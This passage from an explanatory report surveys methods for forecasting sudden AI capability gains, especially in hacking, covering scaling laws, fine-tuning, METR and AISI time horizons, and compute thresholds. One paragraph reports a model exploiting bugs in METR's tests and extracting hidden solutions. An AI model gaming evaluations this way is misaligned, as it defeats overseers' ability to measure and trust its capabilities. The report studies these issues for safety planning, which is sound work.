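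That is a large improvement, but a small average error can hide a large error on a single task. If the forecast were off by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on one other, the average error would still be about two points.

### Forecasting from other developers' models

Training enough small models for a reliable forecast is too expensive for most researchers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used models that others had already trained. They collected test scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain the scores. One factor, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three factors together explained about 97%.

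Within each model family, the general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much compute they needed to reach the same level. Ruan's team therefore expressed each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, a version of effective compute.

They then set aside the 30 models trained with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tried to predict their results from the 47 weaker models. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled as emergent, the weaker models' scores were enough to forecast the rise accurately. Forecasts based on raw training compute were much less accurate. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps also turned out to be smooth S-curves.

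The team published its formulas in May 2024. Four months later, it checked them against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the forecasts held up. This is stronger evidence than the test on hidden models, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted their formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

The method also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, based on weaker models' scores on ordinary tests. Programming skill was one of the best predictors. But the researchers held out only the top tenth of the models, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other, so the forecast had few chances to fail.

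A developer can't use the method in this form before training begins, because it needs the new model's scores on simple tests. It is more useful for deciding which dangerous abilities to look for once an early copy of the model exists. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. His alternative, which separates size from ability and allows for errors in the tests, better predicted scores on unfamiliar tests.

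*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the same idea for dangerous capabilities. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, so the paper suggests using past trials to learn how public test scores relate to the amount of help. A developer could then estimate how much a new model would help as soon as its scores were available. The paper suggests different tests for biology and hacking, which seems sensible given how unevenly Mythos Preview improved.

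Few such trials exist, and a formula fitted to a handful of trials, each as small as Mythos Preview's biology trial, couldn't give precise forecasts.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

All these methods have trouble when every available model scores near zero. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get some information in this case by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt, and that more fine-tuning data raises that loss further.

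A forecaster can use this by fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data. Suppose a model starts to succeed at a loss of 2.2 after training on thousands of examples, at 2.1 after hundreds and at 2.0 after dozens. The trend suggests the loss at which a model would succeed with almost no fine-tuning. Snell's team fitted the trend with this formula:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

D is the number of examples, E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. The researchers forecast the ability of an ordinary model by setting D to the small number of examples in the prompt.

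They tried it on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They used only saved copies of the model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against the models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. By leaving out the later copies of the small model, they also measured how early the forecast would have worked. The last column converts that lead into time, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year:

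| Test | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 5 months |

None of these forecasts extends across a tenfold increase in training compute. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast extended across a thousandfold increase, but it worked only for problems the small models could already solve.

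Snell and colleagues also tested a task closer to today's concerns, a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. Llama 2 models had success rates of only 0.04% to 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

A developer could look for a coming jump in hacking ability by fine-tuning its current models on exploit writing and checking whether they start to succeed. For models with public parameters, this would also show what an attacker could achieve by doing the same. But Snell's team warns that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning could teach a model to write one kind of exploit without showing whether a larger model could carry out a whole attack.

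Changes inside a network during training may also give warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when induction heads would form in particular training runs, based on an earlier change in the network. The forecasts passed a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance. Similar signals might eventually warn a developer partway through a large run, but an induction head is far simpler than the ability to hack.

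Other researchers have forecast dangerous behaviour more directly. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), mentions forecasts by Jones and colleagues of how often a model would help with dangerous chemical synthesis or attempt to gain power. These forecasts cover an existing model's behaviour over many more requests than its developer can test, not what a larger model could do.

### Forecasting agents when compute is secret

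Developers now disclose so little about training compute that outsiders often can't base a forecast on it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on a model's release date. Some of its six methods predict the test score directly. Others first estimate a general measure of ability, either a common factor like Ruan's or a rating based on which of two models' answers people preferred.

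In a test of the methods on past data from 38 models, the most accurate one used release date to predict the common factor, then used that factor to predict the score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points, compared with more than 10 for the best method based on compute. Release date may have worked better because it also reflects improvements in training methods, which raw compute leaves out.

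For the real forecast, the researchers used release dates and people's ratings, since these were available for almost every leading model. They predicted scores for January 2026 with a simple setup and with the best publicly known one:

| Test | Simple setup | Best setup | Expected to reach a high score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (90%) | October 2025 to September 2027 |
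| Cybench, hacking exercises | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (90%) | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.73 | none | December 2026 (1, the expert level) | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The software forecast was a little too high. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available in January 2026. Pimpale's team had assumed that a score of 100% was possible, so faulty problems in the test could explain some of the difference.

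The hacking forecast seems to have been too low. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every Cybench exercise it was given, though the model had up to 30 attempts at each, so the result isn't directly comparable with the forecast of 66%. The researchers had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models.

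The interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years long, so almost no result could have proved it wrong. Such a wide interval is probably appropriate given how little data there was, but a developer could hardly use it to plan safeguards.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Because forecasts of particular abilities are unreliable, safety rules have often used compute to decide when a developer must test for dangerous capabilities. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test a model again once its effective compute had grown fourfold. The rule was based on the assumption that danger rises gradually enough with effective compute that a fourfold increase would not take a model from clearly safe to dangerous.

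That assumption looks reasonable for pretraining alone. A fourfold increase in compute removes about 22% of the reducible loss under the corrected Chinchilla constants. If errors on the earlier 32-step task fell by the same proportion, a model's error rate per step would drop from 10% to 7.8%, and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 3% to 7%.

The main objection is that a model can improve in ways that a count of training compute doesn't measure. AISI's larger token budget had about the same effect as 8.5 times the training compute, more than twice the increase that would have triggered a new test, and it required no training. Anthropic partly dealt with this problem by also requiring tests after six months' worth of progress in post-training and related methods. Some false alarms are also acceptable in a trigger for testing, since each one leads only to an unnecessary round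 of tests.

The version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 relies instead on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do and makes its case for how dangerous they are. This approach doesn't assume a fixed link between compute and danger, so it can account for post-training and how people use the models. But it depends much more on the company's own judgement, and Anthropic's two statements in November 2026 about the AI research threshold show how uncertain that judgement can be.

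### Legal thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Governments also set regulatory thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. GPT-4's training compute is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

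These laws assume only that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best way to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute tends to rise with ability, a developer can calculate it before training ends, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is an even less direct guide to risk than capability, which is itself imperfect. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. If training methods become four times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

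Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. They think regulators should update the thresholds, use compute only as a first filter, and rely on other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes much the same view and says the AI Act and the executive order mainly used compute this way. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. But a compute filter can still miss a small, dangerous model, and raising the threshold to keep up with spending would make that more likely.

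### A common limit based on loss

Pachocki's proposal goes further because it would restrict training itself. He wants OpenAI and its competitors to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI systems better. One possible condition for crossing it is a replacement for the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

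The proposal assumes that a lower loss brings new abilities, including some that nobody knows to test for. Its main attraction is that it could cover dangers a developer hasn't thought of and so can't set a threshold for. It also avoids one weakness of a compute limit, which doesn't account for better training methods that lower the loss without using more compute.

One problem is that the limit would have to apply to companies with different training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes or designs differ, as long as they are trained on the same mixture of data. The relationship between loss and ability can change when the mixture does. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, models trained on one collection of text did better on a reading test than models trained on other data with the same loss on web pages,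 but worse than those with the same loss on computer code.

A company could even exploit this. If the limit used OpenAI's code, the company could train on less code and stay above the limit while its model became much better at biology. Using several kinds of text would make this harder. Pachocki acknowledges that comparisons between companies are difficult, but thinks companies could find a fair method if they were more open about their models.

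The other obvious difficulty is that loss misses gains from post-training, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 illustrate. This is presumably one reason Pachocki wants to include other measurements, but he hasn't said which ones or how much weight they would have. Without them, a developer could keep its loss above the limit and still use post-training to make a model far better at hacking.

Developers could at least plan for a limit on loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute, so a developer could often tell before a large run whether the model's loss was likely to fall below the limit. The developer could then stop before spending most of the money, or design the run to end earlier. However, the forecast would have to come from small models trained with the same new methods as the large one, because a research breakthrough could lower the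 loss well below what a curve fitted to older models predicts.

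## Forecasting jumps from trends over time and expert judgement

Outsiders know when a new model came out but rarely how much compute it used, so they can plot test scores against release dates, fit a line and extend it. The line reflects the combined effect of bigger training runs, better methods and longer running times, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributed.

The weakness is that progress doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose a company's score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and its compute grows 25-fold every two years. On average, its compute grows fivefold a year and its score rises 7 points a year. But if the company makes the whole increase in one training run, its score will stay flat for two years and then rise 14 points at once. After one year, the trend line will be 7 points too high. If someone then decides that progress has stopped,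 their forecast for the following year will be 14 points too low.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks something like this happened with Mythos Preview. He thinks the renewed ability to make models larger is effectively a break in the trend, though he doesn't see the model itself as one, given its size and the time that had passed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that the training run took about 10²⁷ FLOP, and notes that this is roughly the size to expect from the industry's long-run growth in compute. If the guess is right, the run was normal for the industry but could still have been a big step for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have been much smaller.

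### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI measures hacking ability on a suite of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Over the five months from November to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the two estimates imply growth of:

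- 2^(5/8), or about 1.5 times, which would take a horizon of 16 minutes to 25;
- 2^(5/4.7), or about 2.1 times, which would take it to 33.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either line suggested, but AISI can't say precisely how much better. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

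These results don't show that either model's horizon is eight hours or more, because a model can solve a long task and still fail a shorter one that needs something it can't do. Six tasks is also a very small sample. If Mythos Preview could solve 80% of all the hacking tasks that take experts about ten hours, there would be a 26% chance that it could solve all six tasks picked at random. If it could solve 95% of them, the chance would be 74%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a horizon of ten hours and with a much longer one. To find the length at which success falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, but its longest takes 12 hours. Without the token cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

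Before these two models arrived, leaving out any single model changed the February estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5 months, which implies growth of 2 to 2.3 times over five months. This check measures how much the estimate depends on each past model, not whether the next model will follow the same trend. The revision from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter was a better sign of how uncertain the forecast was.

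A chart of release dates can also leave out progress within a single model, such as the gain between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. That seems to favour an isolated break followed by a return to roughly the old pace. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as in the old trend, it would lengthen by only about a third in two months, so a modest gain roughly fits that trend.

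### Lyptus Research and the effect of the token budget

Other estimates of the pace are similar, but they show how much the test conditions matter. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five collections of hacking tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every five months and that the best models could complete six-minute tasks half the time.

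The AI safety company Lyptus Research later used the same method on 291 tasks, with help from ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

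| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 5 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | about 5 months | 2 times | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 5.9 times |

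At Peters' rate, a horizon of six minutes in June 2025 would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus Research's figure of three hours is ten times that. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending cyber task horizons* that he gave models a single shot at each task, while Lyptus Research allowed two million tokens. A forecaster can therefore get the trend right and still be wrong by a factor of ten if the forecast is checked with a more generous test.

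Even two million tokens is a low limit. With ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At a doubling every 5.7 months, a gain that large would take about ten months. The researchers take this as a sign that they are still underestimating the pace of progress.

Testers can afford larger token budgets. AISI says a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although costs add up over many tasks and repeats. It keeps the low cap mainly to compare old and new models, even though the cap makes progress look slower. A forecaster concerned with real attackers should also consider how much an attacker would spend.

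### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

METR publishes the best-known chart of this kind, which covers mostly software tasks. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Success rates vary widely around the average, even between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a modest horizon can still be completely reliable at some dangerous task of about that length.

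METR's suite has the same problem as AISI's. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR could therefore say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warns that measurements above that are unreliable.

Measurements were already imprecise before they reached this limit. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, the top of that range is about 15 months of progress ahead of the bottom. A seven-month jump or slowdown could easily go undetected within that range.

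Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests and extracted hidden solutions. The model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treats those attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers reliable.

METR's results have also depended more on its own analysis as the suite has become too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress. But the mistake affected older models less, so it also made the trend look steeper than it was.

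AISI calculates that METR's time horizons at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 if Mythos Preview is excluded, and every 4 months if it is included. The model therefore hardly changed the trend on these software tasks, which may be partly because METR tested the early version.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts like METR's all exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability inside the company grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than a test that software can score, which is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of automated research. That reason applies less to writing exploits, because success there is also clear-cut.

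### Testing for acceleration

Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose what kind of curve to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each one to the data up to some point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This measures how well each curve forecasts, while an ordinary fit measures only how well it matches past data.

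Epoch examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them: its general capabilities index, METR's 50% time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch can't give a precise growth rate.

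The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks, though it also had little data from before reasoning models. It warns that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. Software can also easily check whether a hacking attempt has worked.

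*Think Fast* (2026) tested models without letting them reason in writing and found much slower progress than METR did. The models' 50% horizon had doubled only about once a year and had just passed three minutes. If written reasoning accounts for most of the difference, much of the recent trend comes from a method that may not keep improving at the same rate.

The pair of lines describes the past well, but forecasting by date is limited because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before those models existed. On Epoch AI's index, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the overall frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so at 6 points a year, the best model of April 2026 would have scored about 141. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored nearly 162, which means the forecast would have been about a year and a half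 behind.

### Where to put the break in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic faced the same choice of line when its own index, the AECI, turned upwards at Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of the break points that Anthropic tried, and they lead to very different forecasts:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Expected gain in the next six months |
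|---|---|---|---|
| No break | about 15.6 | about 15.6 | 8 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 34 points |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the steeper line depends on only two models, announced two months apart. If Mythos Preview had scored a few points lower, or Anthropic had announced it a month later, the slope would be very different. An earlier break includes more models and gives a steadier estimate, but takes longer to reveal a real acceleration.

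Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the change in slope was reasonably stable. It was least sure which benchmarks to include, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the new model's strengths.

Later evidence favours the smaller estimate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend. By November, according to Infobae, METR's review put Anthropic's pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the old one. That is close to the ratio of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, and less than half the ratio of 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6.

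### Near the trend in general, far above it in hacking

Anthropic's chart shows only its own models. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, compares Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The post estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 160 on Epoch's index, roughly one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. On Anthropic's index, it was five to seven months ahead.

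Most of the disagreement arises because Anthropic started behind OpenAI, so much of its large step was catching up. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March. Mythos Preview scored about 5 points above Opus 4.6, its predecessor, but only 2 above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model then available. GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it two weeks later.

The estimated lead also depends on the choice of date. The post used the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but for other models it used the day they became generally available. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, or more than a point a month, so dating Mythos Preview one month later would have erased the lead.

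For hacking, *How good is Mythos?* combined several tests and put the model less than a month ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months ahead at the optimistic end of its range. Epoch AI's later cyber index put it about seven months ahead, and at least three months ahead. The two estimates cover different skills, and Epoch's is the better guide to writing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which showed the largest gaps, were not yet available for the May post, which relied partly on tests that were nearly too easy. The post also used results from a Microsoft test of the early version, which Epoch AI describes as the only test in its collection explicitly about defence.

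A jump in exploit writing barely moves a general index because exploit writing is only a small part of what the index measures. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 skills, and a model is one month ahead of the trend in 19 of them and seven months ahead in exploit writing. On average, the model is 1.3 months ahead. Epoch's index isn't a simple average, but it would dilute the jump in a similar way. All-or-nothing scoring on long tasks can further widen the gap between the model's lead in exploit writing and its lead on the index.

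A model family can stay stronger at some skills than others for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general scores suggest, and worse at mathematics. A forecaster who knew this could have expected a strong Claude model to be especially good at coding. But a lasting strength would also raise Opus 4.6's score, so it can't explain why the next model improved so much.

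### What forecasters expected

People can account for things that no trend line includes, such as a new training method or a company's plans. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about the overall pace of AI progress.

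Experts and superforecasters in the survey estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed.

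Nobody can score this forecast yet. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled falls short of a threefold acceleration, and it is about capabilities at one company, not effective compute. But the panel seems to have been right about the likely source of a speed-up. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and post-training was the part most likely to speed up, and METR has since ruled out faster growth in compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration.

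Forecasts closer to hacking and long agent tasks have mostly been too low:

| Forecast | Made in | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, with the best setup | 2025 | 66% of Cybench's hacking exercises solved in January 2026 | Nearly all solved in February 2026, with up to 30 attempts at each |
| Peters' trend | July 2025 | A 50% cyber horizon of 18 minutes by February 2026 | About three hours, on a more generous test |
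| AISI's trend | November 2025 | An 80% cyber horizon 1.5 times as long after five months | Substantially longer |
| Superforecasters | May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon at three to four hours by the end of 2026 | Reached the same month |

The last row comes from the news aggregator gentic.news, which cites a social media post, so it is weaker evidence than the other rows. According to the site, the result arrived about three weeks after the forecast, but according to METR's own log, METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated a model that already existed.

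Forecasts can also be too high, as Pimpale and colleagues' was, slightly, for fixing software. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a scenario that was much further off. Its author, who admits having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump, converted it into a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and calculated what would happen if horizons then doubled every month. They would have reached about 700 hours by July, but METR thought that GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, was not far above the existing state of the art. The old trend was a better guide than this scenario, which the author had called unlikely.

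Forecasts of the overall pace have had mixed results. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. thezvi thinks the speed-up METR found was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam argues from OpenAI's data on real research tasks that the scenario was much too fast. Both could be right, because a company's models can improve quickly on tests while remaining unreliable in everyday work.

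These forecasts concerned average scores, task lengths or the overall pace of progress, and none singled out a sudden gain in writing exploits. Even with accurate forecasts of those things, a developer in late 2025 wouldn't have known which safeguards its next model would need.

The clearest warning about Mythos Preview came from observing the model during training. Anthropic says early signs suggested very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Six weeks is enough time to restrict access to a model, but probably not to build new safeguards or fix the world's software.

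### Comparing the methods

| Method | Lead time | Record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models made by the same recipe | Months, before the large run starts | Very accurate for GPT-4's loss and for problems that small models sometimes solve | Abilities that no small model shows, and later changes to post-training |
| Fine-tuning current models | 5 to 11 months in tests | Good on four simple tests; untried on long attacks | Skills that work only in combination |
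| Trends in one field over time | Up to a year or so | Too low for hacking in late 2025 and early 2026 | New methods and sudden steps in scale |
| A general index over time | Up to a year or so | Mythos Preview came within a month or two of the industry's trend | A jump in a single skill |
| Expert panels | Years | Largely unresolved; one forecast came true months early | Anything the questions leave out |
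| Tests of early versions | Weeks | Gave Anthropic six weeks' warning of a strong model | Gains from later training or longer runs |

The methods fail in different ways, so a developer can use one where another fails. A trend in hacking scores gives enough time to prepare but no warning of a sudden jump. A planned increase in compute does give that warning, but only to the company making it. Outsiders can still allow for a jump as large as the last one.

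Suppose that a safety policy requires new safeguards once models reach an 80% cyber horizon of eight hours, and that the safeguards take six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that relied on the trend would start work when its models reached about 3 hours and 20 minutes. To allow for a model seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch estimates Mythos Preview was, it would start at about 70 minutes. To allow for one 13 months ahead, the top of Epoch's range, it would start at about half an hour. Starting that early means that some safeguards will be ready long before they are needed, but this is much better than having a dangerous model without safeguards.
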